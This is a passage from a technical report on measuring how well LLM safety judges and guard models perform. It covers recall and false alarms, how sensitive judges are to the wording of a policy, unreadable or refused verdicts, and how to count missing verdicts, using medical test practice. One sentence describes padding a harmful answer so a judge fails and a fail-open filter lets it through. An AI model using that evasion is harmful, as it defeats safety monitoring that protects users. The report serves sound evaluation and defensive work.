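| Llama Guard 4 | 0.385 | 6 | 65.8% | 9 | 2.2% |
| Claude judge | 0.319 | 7 | 0.6% | 1 | 21% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.309 | 8 | 55.3% | 8 | 7.3% |
| StrongREJECT | 0.289 | 9 | 10.0% | 2 | 22% |

The Claude judge and Llama Guard 3 have almost the same F1, but the Claude judge misses fewer than 1% of harmful responses, while Llama Guard 3 misses more than half. In 10,000 responses like these, the Claude judge would miss about 3 harmful responses and raise about 2,030 false alarms, while Llama Guard 3 would miss about 265 and raise about 690 (own calculation). The Claude judge is the better choice if a miss is more than about five times as bad as a false alarm.

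Of the two encoders, Ettin-150M has the higher F1, but Ettin-400M misses about a third as many harmful responses. Their areas under the ROC curve are nearly equal, at 0.939 and 0.929, so much of the difference may come from their thresholds. Jeon and colleagues recommend encoders as a first filter in front of a slower judge. A first filter needs high recall, so Ettin-400M suits that role better at these thresholds, despite its lower F1. Speed is a strong reason to use either encoder. On the same hardware, Ettin-150M processed up to 245 conversations per second and Llama Guard 4 about 1.3.

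The reference labels make it hard to say which judge is best. Jeon and colleagues write that they took the labels from the benchmarks' prompts and didn't label the responses. Yet the published precision and recall imply that only about 4.8% of the test items are harmful (own calculation), which is hard to reconcile with labels taken from prompts, since most of the prompts were written to elicit harmful answers. The AILuminate and JailbreakBench judges may also have an advantage, because they follow the methods of the two benchmarks that supplied the prompts. The changes in rank from one metric to another are more reliable than the ranks themselves, because they follow from how the metrics weight the same errors.

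Jeon and colleagues also report results for a subset on which the judges largely agree. The Claude judge's F1 rises from 0.319 to 0.999 there, and they attribute the general improvement to cleaner labels. For the seven decoder judges, however, the filter necessarily removes every false alarm, because it keeps a response as safe only if none of them flagged it. Their precision is therefore 1, and their F1 depends only on recall. Llama Guard 4's F1 rises from 0.385 to 0.499, even though it still misses two thirds of the harmful responses in this subset.

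### Strict and lenient policies

Whether a judge's "safe" label counts as a miss depends on the policy behind the reference label. In one C-SafeQA case, a user asks for a Chinese translation of a French sentence that calls smoking one of life's pleasures and dismisses warnings about it as scaremongering, and the model translates it accurately. The reference label is unsafe because the policy treats a faithful translation of harmful content as harmful unless the response adds a warning or criticism. YuFeng-XGuard labelled the translation safe, which counts as a miss here but would be correct under a policy that allows plain translation.

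Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, measured how much the policy matters by changing only its text. Their judges read a written policy and a record of what an AI agent did, then decided whether the agent had acted safely. A strict and a lenient policy covered the same six kinds of harm. Sharing any user data was unsafe under the strict policy unless the user had authorised that exact recipient. Under the lenient one, it was unsafe only with clear evidence that the user hadn't authorised the recipient or that the disclosure caused significant harm. When in doubt, judges were instructed to choose "unsafe" under the strict policy and to lean towards "safe" under the lenient one.

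Each judge labelled the same 200 records under both policies. "Clear cases" are the 150 records that human annotators labelled the same way under strict and lenient guidelines. The last column shows the largest effect of rewording the policy without changing its meaning, after subtracting the changes that occur when the same prompt is rerun. This column leaves out Gemini's unreadable replies.

| Judge | Verdicts changed, strict to lenient | Changed on clear cases | Largest effect of rewording |
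|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70.5% | 68.0% | 9.1 points |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 61.5% | 58.7% | 2.7 points |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59.0% | not reported | 0.0 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35.0% | 30.0% | 10.4 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.0% | 31.3% | 6.4 points |

Of the 516 changed verdicts, 515 went from unsafe to safe. The lenient policy therefore lowers both recall and FPR against any fixed set of reference labels, much as a higher threshold would. A recall figure for DeepSeek-V3.2 as a judge means little unless the policy is stated, since the model changed its verdict on most of the records when the policy changed.

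Weng and colleagues regard these changes as a good sign because they show that the policy shifts judges' verdicts in the right direction. However, the clear cases suggest that the shift is too strong. Human annotators gave those records the same label under both sets of guidelines, so a judge that changes its verdict disagrees with them at least once. But the annotators used the original ASSEBench guidelines, and the two policies in this experiment may differ more than those guidelines did.

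In Weng and colleagues' results, real changes of policy had at least three times as large an effect on every judge as equivalent rewrites, although the paper says judges react to both with comparable strength. The effect of rewording is still large enough to distort comparisons. Moving a policy's exceptions to the front, without changing what they allowed, altered 9.1% of DeepSeek's verdicts beyond the usual variation, while the recall of MD-Judge and the looser version of Qwen3Guard in C-SafeQA differs by only 1.4 points. Adding irrelevant details to the policy, such as a version number and a review date, changed between 2.5% and 10.5% of the verdicts of each of the four smaller judges, mostly from safe to unsafe.

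## Why do LLM judges return outputs that cannot be read as a verdict, and how often?

LLM judges mostly return unusable outputs because they use the wrong format, stop before the verdict, leave fields empty, or refuse to score sensitive material. The share of unusable outputs depends heavily on the judge and its prompt. In studies from 2026, it ranges from almost zero to a high of more than 80%, for one judge in one language. Some methods that make more replies readable don't improve the verdicts, and forcing a format can turn a refusal into a guess.

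### Two meanings of validity

Researchers often call a judge's reply "valid" if a program can read a verdict from it, and the valid-output rate is the share of calls that produce such a reply. In measurement theory, however, a test is valid if it measures what it claims to measure. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026), an audit of cybersecurity tests for language models, studies whether scores are reliable and notes that a test can give consistent results without measuring the real-world ability it is supposed to measure. A safety judge that returned "unsafe" whenever a response mentioned a weapon would have a perfect valid-output rate even though it detected a topic rather than harm.

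A high valid-output rate doesn't show that the verdicts match human labels. In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) asked 32 models to rate how responsible a person in a story was for a bad outcome, choosing from "no", "low", "medium" and "high". When Gemma 3 1B had to answer directly, all its replies were readable, but only 16% matched the human label, compared with the 25% expected from choosing at random. When it reasoned step by step, 99.9% of its replies were readable and 39% matched.

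### Replies in the wrong format

Many judges have to reply in JSON, a text format that programs can easily read. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) had judges compare two answers to a user's request and return a JSON object naming the winner, "A", "B" or "tie". Their parser accepted the object only if the reply contained nothing else. In 211 of 612 replies, one judge, Devstral Small 2, put the object inside Markdown code fences (marks that make text display as code), and the parser rejected all 211.

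Usami and colleagues used two prompts that ended with the same format instructions. The neutral prompt asked for the better answer, and the strict one told the judge to name a winner only if its advantage was material. Devstral added the marks in 188 of 306 replies to the neutral prompt (61%) and 23 of 306 replies to the strict one (8%), so wording unrelated to the format changed the failure rate.

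Sometimes the format instructions cause unreadable outputs. In one test in Berriche and colleagues' audit, the prompt gave the answer format as "ANSWER: X". Gemma-4 copied the placeholder, and two other models returned mostly empty replies. Removing the placeholder fixed the problem. The models were taking a test rather than judging, but a judge prompt with a similar template could fail the same way.

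### Replies that stop too early

When a judge reasons before giving its verdict, a reply that is cut short will lack the verdict. In *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering*, Katzy, Huang and colleagues (2026) used eight judges to assess code comments that language models had written in five languages. Some judges repeated themselves until the reply broke off.

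Long inputs can have the same effect. In *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026), six judges scored the tool calls that AI agents planned for users' requests. The judges failed most often on the longest plans, which nearly reached the limit on how much text some judges could process.

The tester's settings can also cut off a reply. In another test that Berriche and colleagues audited, the software stopped each reply at the first line break. Qwen3.6 starts with its reasoning, so it was cut off before it answered and scored 0.0%. With that setting removed and enough room for the reasoning, it scored 85.9%. A tester who allows a judge only a few tokens, because the verdict is a single word, risks the same result.

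### Well-formed replies with nothing in them

Katzy and colleagues also found replies in valid JSON with empty fields. These were rare overall but concentrated in one judge, Qwen3-VL-235B. When it reasoned step by step, more than 60% of its replies about Polish comments and more than 80% of those about Dutch comments were empty.

Empty fields are easier to overlook than broken JSON because the parser reports no error. A program that defaults to "safe", like the Llama Guard 3 wrapper, would label all of these outputs as safe. A tester therefore needs to check both that the JSON is valid and that the verdict field contains a permitted label.

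### Judges that refuse to score

A safety judge has to read harmful requests, and its own safeguards may stop it from answering. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) used Claude to score Portuguese-language models from 1 to 10 on questions that included six about safety. Claude refused to score any model's answer to two of the six, whatever the answer was. The service marks such a refusal as a successful reply, so software that checks only for errors doesn't detect it.

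The average for the safety category therefore covered four questions instead of six, and the published results didn't show this. Menezes and colleagues found the same gap in eight earlier result files from their project. They now print the number of scored items beside each average and count the judge's refusals separately. All the models were missing scores for the same two questions, so they were still compared on the same items, but the averages leave out whatever those two questions tested.

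### How often it happens

The table gives the rates in the six studies.

| Study | What the judges assessed | Unusable outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Berriche and colleagues | Answers to 48,662 cybersecurity questions by ten models | Almost none in 486,620 calls to one judge, GPT-5.4 |
| Yu and colleagues | Responsibility and blame in stories | 1.5% across 32 models |
| Verma and colleagues | Tool calls by AI agents | About 3.3% across six judges, after two retries |
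| Usami and colleagues | Pairs of answers | 0% to 0.2% for five judges, 5.4% for gpt-oss-20b, 34.5% for Devstral Small 2 |
| Katzy and colleagues | Code comments in five languages | Low for most of eight judges, over 20% for gpt-oss-20b |
| Menezes and colleagues | Answers to six safety questions | Two of the six questions, for every model |

These rates aren't directly comparable because Usami and colleagues counted failures before any repair, Yu and colleagues after a tolerant parser had searched the reply for a label, and Verma and colleagues after retrying. Only Menezes and colleagues' figure concerns safety questions, and it comes from very few items. Judges that read mostly harmful text may refuse more often than the other five studies suggest.

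The average rate of unreadable replies can also be low even when one judge fails often in a particular setting. Yu and colleagues' 1.5% is an average over almost a million replies. Among these, about a third of Qwen2-1.5B's replies on responsibility were unreadable when it reasoned step by step, although all were readable when it answered directly (own calculation).

Small failure rates add up when a verdict needs several calls. Katzy and colleagues, in one set-up, split their list of possible errors into seven groups and called the judge once per group for each comment. If 1% of calls failed independently, about 7% of comments would be missing at least one reply (own calculation). A safety judge that checks each harm category in a separate call has the same problem.

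### Why the failures are not a random sample

If unusable outputs struck at random, the remaining cases would still represent the whole test. All the studies that looked found patterns instead:

- **Prompt and question.** Llama 3.1 8B always gave Yu and colleagues a readable answer when asked for the answer alone. With step-by-step reasoning, 88% of its replies about responsibility were readable and 98% of those about blame, although both used the same kinds of story and the same four labels.
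- **Language.** Qwen3-VL-235B returned readable JSON almost every time in most of Katzy and colleagues' settings, but often failed when it reasoned about Greek comments.
- **Length.** Verma and colleagues' missing verdicts were concentrated on the longest outputs of two models, GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 70B. They were spread evenly over the different workflow structures in the test.
- **Content.** Under the neutral prompt, Devstral's replies were unreadable for 22 of 102 pairs of identical answers, but for 166 of 204 comparisons between different answers.

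Failures caused by the length or content of the text being judged are the most worrying for safety tests. A chatbot's refusal is often short and a full set of harmful instructions is often long, so a judge that fails on long text would probably leave more unsafe outputs than safe ones without a readable verdict. A judge that refuses sensitive material may give no verdict on the most dangerous cases. Recall and the false positive rate on the cases with readable verdicts could then differ from their values on the full set.

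### Tolerant parsing

The simplest repair is a parser that ignores harmless differences in format. Removing the code fences would probably have made all 211 of Devstral's rejected replies readable. Usami and colleagues chose not to do this because they were testing the model, prompt and parser together as one judge, and had fixed all three in advance. They had also set a 1% limit on unreadable replies, which Devstral exceeded, so they reported no results for it. They excluded gpt-oss-20b for the same reason, although it had picked the better answer 98% of the time under the neutral prompt.

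Fixing the parsing rule beforehand stops researchers from choosing whichever parser gives the result they like. A team that wants to use a judge can still write a parser that removes such marks, fix that rule before the test, and report how many replies needed it. The choice of rule can change a score greatly. In Berriche and colleagues' audit, the same replies from the model Primus-Merged scored 0.3% when the whole reply had to match the correct answer and 80.0% when only the beginning had to match.

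A parser can also find verdicts that aren't there. One test in the audit limited answers to five tokens, but the service hosting GPT-5.4 required a higher limit, so every request failed. GPT-5.4 still scored 0.3% because the program found matching letters in the error messages. Yu and colleagues' parser looks for an answer in the requested box. If it finds none, it takes the last label word in the reply. One of the labels is "no", so an unboxed reply ending "there is no way to decide" would count as "no".

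Berriche and colleagues instead had GPT-5.4 extract and grade the answer in one call, with instructions not to infer an answer that the model being graded hadn't given. In one case, Llama 3.3 named the correct type of software weakness, then argued for several others without settling on one. A search for the right label would have given it credit, but GPT-5.4 recorded no answer. A human check agreed with GPT-5.4 on all 80 randomly chosen cases. GPT-5.4 was right on 113 of 120 cases selected for difficulty, and its mistakes included giving credit for answers the graded model hadn't committed to.

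### Retries

Retrying works when failures are random. If each call had a 5% chance of failing, only about one case in 8,000 would still lack a verdict after two retries (own calculation). Verma and colleagues retried their missing verdicts twice and recovered fewer than 5% of them. Most of the missing verdicts had a cause that retrying didn't remove, such as an output too long for the judge.

The same goes for a refusal that depends only on the question, like Claude's in the Portuguese test. A different judge or a person would have to score those items. Retrying with a different prompt may help, but the recovered verdicts then come from a differently configured judge, whose error rates may differ.

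### Forced output formats

Some systems let an operator force the format by blocking every token that would break it. If "safe" and "unsafe" are the only permitted replies, the judge always returns one of them. Suppose that without this restriction the judge had a 90% chance of starting a refusal, a 6% chance of saying "unsafe" and a 4% chance of saying "safe". The forced reply is "unsafe", and it doesn't show the 90% chance of a refusal.

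Even without blocked tokens, a judge can return a readable verdict when there is nothing to judge. Usami and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B pairs of answers that were both empty or both only blank space. It named a winner in all 80 trials, although a tie was allowed. The trials repeated only two prompts, so they don't show how common this behaviour is. A tester can avoid it by filtering out empty responses before judging.

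Prompts often give a judge a default answer, which also puts a guess where a verdict is missing. Verma and colleagues' prompt made full marks the default score when judges had no reference answer. Changing the default to half marks raised the judges' agreement with a rule-based scorer on hard tasks by 5.6 percentage points for the weakest model's outputs, but by at most 1 point for those of the three strongest. Some of the original scores for weak models therefore reflected the default rather than an assessment of the output.

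Asking for a structured reply can improve verdicts, but the evidence is mixed. When one of Verma and colleagues' judges had a reference answer, its agreement with the scorer was 4.8 to 6.5 points higher with a prompt that asked for a separate JSON score on each of four criteria than with one that allowed free text. With a different judge and model, agreement rose 3.9 points on easy tasks and fell 0.8 points on hard ones. This experiment changed the prompt and didn't block any tokens, and the gain may come more from the separate criteria than from the JSON.

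A format can also let the judge decline to decide, for example with a "cannot tell" label. Usami and colleagues' strict prompt did something somewhat similar by telling judges to choose "tie" when the evidence was insufficient. Under this prompt, Qwen2.5-32B gave 19 fewer wrong verdicts in 204 comparisons than under the neutral prompt, but also 48 fewer correct ones. If the only change was that it withheld these 67 verdicts, about 72% of them would have been correct, compared with 88% of the verdicts it still gave (own calculation). Forced answers in such cases would therefore be right more often than a coin toss but less often than the judge's other verdicts. The strict prompt didn't help every judge. Qwen3.6 chose "tie" more often under it but still made five more wrong choices.

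## How should unusable outputs be counted?

A tester can leave unusable outputs out of the metrics, count them as "safe", count them as "unsafe", or report them as a third outcome. This choice alone can change a judge's recall by 30 percentage points. In a live filter, recall and the false positive rate (FPR) depend on how the program handles a reply it can't parse. In a test, it is best to publish the number of unusable outputs separately for unsafe and safe cases, so readers can calculate the metrics under any rule.

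### Four conventions and their formulas

Suppose a judge is asked to label 1,000 outputs, of which 200 are unsafe and 800 are safe. It returns no readable verdict on 60 of the unsafe outputs and flags 126 of the other 140. It returns no readable verdict on 40 of the safe outputs and flags 38 of the other 760.

| | Reference label: unsafe | Reference label: safe |
|---|---|---|
| Judge says unsafe | 126 (TP) | 38 (FP) |
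| Judge says safe | 14 (FN) | 722 (TN) |
| No readable verdict | 60 (m_U) | 40 (m_S) |
| Total | 200 (U) | 800 (S) |

| Unusable outputs | Recall | FPR | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | TP / (TP + FN) | FP / (FP + TN) | 90% and 5% |
| Counted as safe | TP / U | FP / S | 63% and 4.75% |
| Counted as unsafe | (TP + m_U) / U | (FP + m_S) / S | 93% and 9.75% |
| Third outcome | TP / U, with m_U / U beside it | FP / S, with m_S / S beside it | 63% caught and 30% without a verdict; 4.75% flagged and 5% without a verdict |

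The 90% is recall among readable verdicts, and the 63% is recall over all unsafe outputs. The link between them is the valid-output rate on unsafe outputs, which is 140 out of 200, or 70%:

recall over all unsafe outputs = recall among readable verdicts × valid-output rate on unsafe outputs

F1 is 0.83 if the tester excludes the unusable outputs, 0.69 if the tester counts them as safe and 0.80 if the tester counts them as unsafe. If the tester is using the judge to measure how often a chatbot is unsafe, the reported rates are 18.2%, 16.4% and 26.4% respectively, while the true rate is 20%.

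Leaving out the 60 cases gives a fair estimate of what recall would have been with a verdict on every output only if those cases are no harder to judge than the other 140. Recall and FPR are each calculated within a single class, so they aren't biased just because the judge fails to give a readable verdict more often on unsafe outputs than on safe ones. That difference does bias precision and F1, which depend on the mix of the two classes. In the example, unsafe outputs are 20% of all outputs but only 15.6% of those with readable verdicts. Precision is therefore 77% among readable verdicts, but it would be 82% if the judge had answered every time with the same recall and FPR.

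### What a live system does with an unreadable reply

A live filter has to either allow or block every output, even when the judge's reply is unreadable. If the program allows those outputs, as the Llama Guard 3 wrapper does when a reply is garbled, the filter in the example has a recall of 63% and an FPR of 4.75%. If the program blocks them, recall is 93% and FPR is 9.75%. A test report that left these cases out would show a recall of 90%, which differs from the live filter's recall under either rule.

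Blocking the unreadable cases stops 60 more unsafe outputs in the example and adds 40 false alarms, but the tradeoff is worse when unsafe outputs are rarer. If only 1% of 10,000 outputs were unsafe, blocking would stop 30 more unsafe outputs and add 495 false alarms. It would then be worthwhile only if a missed harm were at least 495 / 30, or 16.5, times as bad as a false alarm. If the judge failed equally often on both classes, the ratio would be 99, the same as for blocking outputs at random. An unreadable reply is therefore evidence that the output is unsafe only if the judge fails more often on unsafe outputs than on safe ones.

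An attacker can also exploit a rule that lets answers through when the judge's output is unusable. Very long text makes some judges fail, so the attacker can pad a harmful answer until the judge fails. Recall against that attacker could be far below 63%.

A program can also send the unreadable cases to a different judge or to a person. If a second judge caught 80% of the 60 unsafe outputs and flagged 10% of the 40 safe ones, the whole system would have a recall of 87% and an FPR of 5.25%. The system would need the second judge for only one output in ten. Operators should test the second judge on the cases where the first one failed, because those cases may be unusually hard.

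### Two benchmarks with different rules

In C-SafeQA, Yang and colleagues tested seven guard models on Chinese text and excluded unusable outputs from the metrics. They couldn't convert 625 outputs from NeMo Guard, 119 from WildGuard and 9 from MD-Judge into labels. They report the number of usable verdicts beside each guard's results and warn that the metrics apply only to outputs that could be converted.

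NeMo Guard and WildGuard failed more often on the 465 responses whose reference label stayed in dispute. NeMo Guard failed on 31 of them (6.7%), compared with 1.7% of the other 35,043 responses. WildGuard's rates were 1.7% and 0.3% (own calculation). Almost four fifths of the disputed responses come from two kinds of disguised request that involve encoded text, which may be hard for both guards and reviewers.

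An empty answer from the chatbot under test is different from an empty reply from the judge. Three of the chatbots' answers in C-SafeQA were empty, and Yang and colleagues labelled them safe because they gave no harmful help. That label is reasonable, but an empty reply from a judge doesn't show whether the chatbot's answer is safe.

Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, counted empty labels from an LLM judge as "false". They tested whether chatbots give more harmful answers when they receive documents along with a question. Five models answered 346 harmful questions under four conditions: with no documents, with a document that contained the answer, with documents on the same topic that didn't contain it, and with random documents. The judge, Claude Opus 4.7, then marked each of the 6,920 responses "true" if it conveyed the specific harmful content of a reference answer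 and "false" if it didn't. Claude returned an empty label for 5% of the responses, or about 346.

When empty labels count as "false", 24.3% of all responses count as conveying the harmful content. The share would be about 25.6% if the empty labels were excluded, and 29.3% if all of them should have been "true" (own calculation). Indira Saravanan and Fraser don't say why the labels were empty. If Claude's safeguards stopped it from labeling the most harmful responses, "false" would be a poor guess, because many of the empty labels should have been "true".

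The empty labels probably don't change the main result, which is that all five models conveyed the harmful content much more often when a document contained it. The smallest increase was for Phi-4, from 10.4% to 41.0%, a difference of about 106 responses. The empty labels would cancel this increase only if nearly a third of them belonged to Phi-4's answers without documents and all of those should have been "true". They could more easily change close rankings. With the answer in a document, Llama 3.1 8B conveyed the harmful content in 41.3% of cases and Phi-4 in 41.0%, a difference of one response (own calculation).

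A second judge in the same study, Claude Sonnet 4.6, sorted 4,065 refusals by reason: safety, lack of information, or "other". It returned an empty label for 4% of them, and these went into "other". When Indira Saravanan and Fraser read responses in that category, most looked like safety refusals. Counting the empty labels as "other" mixes cases the judge placed in that category with cases it never sorted, and probably makes safety refusals look rarer than they were. A separate "no label" category would have avoided both problems.

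### Worst-case bounds

When a judge gives no verdict on some cases, a tester can still calculate the range for its recall and FPR. Recall must lie between TP / U, if the judge would have missed every unsafe case without a verdict, and (TP + m_U) / U, if it would have caught them all. Likewise, FPR must lie between FP / S and (FP + m_S) / S. The width of each range is the share of that class without a verdict. In the example, recall lies between 63% and 93%, so the 90% calculated from readable verdicts alone is close to the upper limit.

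The method needs no assumption about why the judge failed, but the range can be too wide to use. This happened with Gemini 3 Flash, one of the judges in Weng and colleagues' study of policy wording. The study had 245 records for Gemini and three rewordings of the policy for each, all with the same meaning, which made 735 comparisons. In 153 of these, Gemini's reply to the reworded policy was malformed.

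The rate of changed verdicts, beyond those that change on a simple rerun, is 7.6% in the 582 comparisons with readable replies. If all 153 failures count as changed verdicts, the rate is 26.6%. The other three judges in the main comparison had no such failures, so each has a single rate, between 1.1% and 3.6%.

The 7.6% that Weng and colleagues call the lower bound leaves out the failed comparisons, which amounts to assuming that Gemini's verdict would have changed in them as often as in the rest. If it would never have changed in them, the rate would be lower, at about 6%. Both published figures also leave out 55 of the original 300 records because Gemini's replies had already been unreadable when the same prompt was rerun. With those records included, the rate could be anywhere from about 5% to about 40% (own calculation).

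A range this wide matters for some comparisons but not others. Weng and colleagues combine the excess rate with two other measures in a score from 0 to 1, where 1 means that only real changes of policy affect the verdict. Gemini scores 0.03 if the failures count as changed verdicts and 0.41 if they don't count. Claude Haiku 4.5 scores 0.47, which is higher than Gemini either way. DeepSeek-V3.2 scores 0.28, which is inside Gemini's range. The paper states at one point that Gemini is the worst judge across the whole range, but its own figures put Gemini below DeepSeek only if the failures count as changed verdicts.

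Weng and colleagues correctly argue that a judge that can't reliably return a verdict is a less reliable evaluator. But a malformed reply is different from a changed verdict and needs a different remedy, since a better output format might fix malformed replies without preventing changed verdicts. The 26.6% is useful as a limit but would be misleading as an estimate of how sensitive Gemini is to wording.

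### Bounds for NeMo Guard

Of NeMo Guard's 625 unusable outputs in C-SafeQA, 594 were on responses with a safe or unsafe reference label. Yang and colleagues don't say how many of those responses were unsafe, but their published metrics make it possible to work this out:

1. Precision is 53.06%, so there are 53.06 / 46.94, or 1.130, true positives for each false positive.
2. Recall is 25.67% and FPR is 5.65%. The ratio of unsafe to safe responses among the readable verdicts is therefore 1.130 × 5.65 / 25.67, or 0.249.
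3. NeMo Guard gave 34,449 readable verdicts, so about 6,863 of them were on unsafe responses.
4. The test has 7,040 unsafe responses, which leaves about 177 without a verdict.

Rounding in the published percentages makes this figure uncertain by several responses, but accuracy and F1 narrow it down. Only one pair of counts, 1,761 true positives and 1,558 false positives, fits all five published metrics. With these counts, 180 or 181 of the missing verdicts are for unsafe responses. The same method works for WildGuard, which lacks 111 verdicts on responses with a reference label. All figures in the table except the published ones are this report's own calculations.

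| | NeMo Guard | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses without a verdict | about 180 (2.6%) | about 37 (0.5%) |
| Safe responses without a verdict | about 414 (1.5%) | about 74 (0.3%) |
| Recall, as published | 25.7% | 23.1% |
| Recall, possible range | 25.0% to 27.6% | 23.0% to 23.5% |
| FPR, as published | 5.65% | 3.13% |
| FPR, possible range | 5.6% to 7.0% | 3.1% to 3.4% |
| F1, as published | 34.6% | 34.1% |
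| F1, possible range | 32.7% to 36.8% | 33.7% to 34.6% |

Both guards failed to return a verdict nearly twice as often on unsafe responses as on safe ones. However the missing verdicts are counted, though, NeMo Guard has the higher recall and WildGuard the lower FPR, because the guards' ranges of possible values don't overlap on either metric.

The guards' order on F1 does depend on how the missing verdicts are counted. The published results leave them out, and NeMo Guard leads by half a percentage point. Both guards have an F1 of 34.0% if the missing verdicts count as safe, and WildGuard leads by one point if they count as errors. Fewer than 2% of NeMo Guard's verdicts are missing, yet its F1 could fall anywhere in a four-point range.

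### How medical researchers count inconclusive tests

Medical researchers have the same problem with blurred scans and failed blood tests. In *Diagnostic accuracy studies*, Shinkins, Thompson and colleagues show that research on test accuracy often overlooks such results, and warn that this can lead to misleading conclusions about how accurate and useful a test is. Part of the problem is that the usual two-by-two table, which compares test results with patients' true conditions, has no place for a test without a result.

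The remedy is to add a third row, giving a 3×2 table like the one above for the 1,000 outputs. Simel and colleagues proposed this table, according to the review *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*. The EQUATOR Network's reporting guidance, *15. Indeterminate results*, cites their 1987 paper. Schuetz and colleagues later added a third column for patients whose true condition the reference test can't settle. In C-SafeQA, that column would hold the 465 disputed responses, including the 31 on which NeMo Guard failed.

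Shinkins and colleagues also separate valid inconclusive results from invalid ones. They put the valid ones in the 3×2 table and the invalid ones, together with missing results, in a second table that is also split by true condition. This distinction suits LLM judges well, because a "cannot tell" label answers the question and belongs with the judge's other verdicts, while broken JSON is a technical failure that a different parser might repair and belongs in the second table.

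For the analysis, many medical researchers follow a rule called "intention to diagnose". *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that an inconclusive result counts as a false negative if the patient has the disease and as a false positive if the patient doesn't. It is therefore an error in both cases. For a safety judge, the formulas are

- recall = TP / U
- FPR = (FP + m_S) / S

In the example, recall is 63% and FPR is 9.75%, the worse of the two possible values for each.

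How unusable outputs are counted can change results considerably. Schuetz and colleagues pooled studies of CT scans used to detect narrowed heart arteries. When unreadable scans were left out, recall was 98.2% and a positive scan multiplied the odds of disease by 9.1. Counting them as errors lowered recall to 92.7% and the multiplier to 4.4. The FPR roughly doubled, from about 11% to 21% (own calculation from these figures).

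*Large Language Models Meet Gynecologic Ultrasound* applied the rule to ChatGPT, testing it on 300 growths in or near the ovaries, 155 of them malignant. The study counted an inconclusive reply as a false negative if the growth was malignant and as a false positive if it was benign. Its table splits each error count into wrong answers and inconclusive ones, and a second analysis leaves out the inconclusive replies, so readers can see how much the rule affects the results.

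Ma, Suri and Chu (2014), in *A trivariate meta-analysis of diagnostic studies accounting for prevalence and non-evaluable subjects*, tested intention to diagnose on simulated data and found that it underestimates accuracy. They propose a statistical model that treats unreadable results as missing. Their criticism matters most when the researcher wants to know how accurate the test would be if every scan were readable, because counting every unreadable scan as an error is then too harsh. It is a fairer measure of what the test achieves in a clinic, where a patient with an unreadable scan still has no diagnosis.

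Another weakness of the rule is that no safety filter can have the pair of rates it gives. To have a recall of 63% and an FPR of 9.75%, a program would have to let the unreadable unsafe outputs through and block the unreadable safe ones. A real program treats all unreadable cases alike, so they either lower its recall or cause more false alarms. Intention to diagnose works as a penalty when a tester ranks judges, but it doesn't predict how a filter will perform.

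*Diagnostic Accuracy of Clinical Tests Assessing Ligamentous Injury*, a review of tests for ankle injuries, uses a rule closer to that of a live filter. It counts patients as injured if pain or swelling made their test uninterpretable, because a clinician would become more suspicious. It counts results that were only slightly suspicious as negative. An operator can likewise choose a rule for unreadable replies based on what the system will do with them.

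### One combined score or a separate valid-output rate

A combined score, such as recall over all unsafe outputs, has the advantage that a judge can't raise it by failing to return a readable verdict. Suppose the judge in the example also returned nothing readable for the 14 unsafe outputs that it labelled safe. Its recall among readable verdicts would rise from 90% to 100%, because the only unsafe outputs with readable verdicts would be the 126 it caught. Its recall over all unsafe outputs would stay at 63%. Testers who publish only scores that leave out unusable outputs therefore reward judges that fail to return readable verdicts on hard cases.

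Leaving out unusable outputs also means comparing judges on different cases. NeMo Guard's published metrics cover 34,449 responses and WildGuard's cover 34,932. A tester can restrict the comparison to responses that both judges could label, but then learns little about the cases where either judge failed.

A combined score doesn't show why a judge missed unsafe outputs. A judge that always returns a verdict and catches 63% of unsafe outputs has the same recall over all unsafe outputs as the judge in the example. A more tolerant parser or a higher limit on reply length might bring the example judge's recall close to 90%, but wouldn't help the other judge, which is worse at recognising harm.

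In their study of how models assign blame, Yu and colleagues calculated accuracy from the readable replies and reported valid-output rates separately, because high agreement with human labels doesn't establish that a model reliably gives an answer. Their second metric checks whether a model ranks the people in a story in the same order as the human annotators did. One unreadable reply removes the whole story, so exclusions can add up quickly. If 88% of replies were readable and failures were independent, only about 68% of stories with three people would remain (own calculation).

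The valid-output rate is needed for each class, because a single rate for the whole test can hide missing verdicts in one class. In the example, the overall rate is 90%, but the judge gave no verdict on 30% of the unsafe outputs. With the rate for each class, plus recall and FPR among readable verdicts, readers can calculate recall and FPR under every convention. If v is the valid-output rate on unsafe outputs and r is recall among readable verdicts, then recall is r × v when unusable outputs count as safe and r × v + (1 − v) when they count as unsafe. The same formulas give FPR if v is the valid-output rate on safe outputs and r is replaced by FPR among readable verdicts.

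Raw counts are better still. The six numbers in a 3×2 table take up less space than a paragraph of percentages, and they would have shown NeMo Guard's missing verdicts directly, with no need to reconstruct them from rounded figures. Readers also need the counts to calculate margins of error. The counts depend on how the tester read the replies, so Weng and colleagues ask testers to disclose the parsing rule, the number of retries and whether the system forced an output format. For a filter already in use, the operator has decided what happens to unreadable replies, so recall and FPR calculated under that rule describe what users get.
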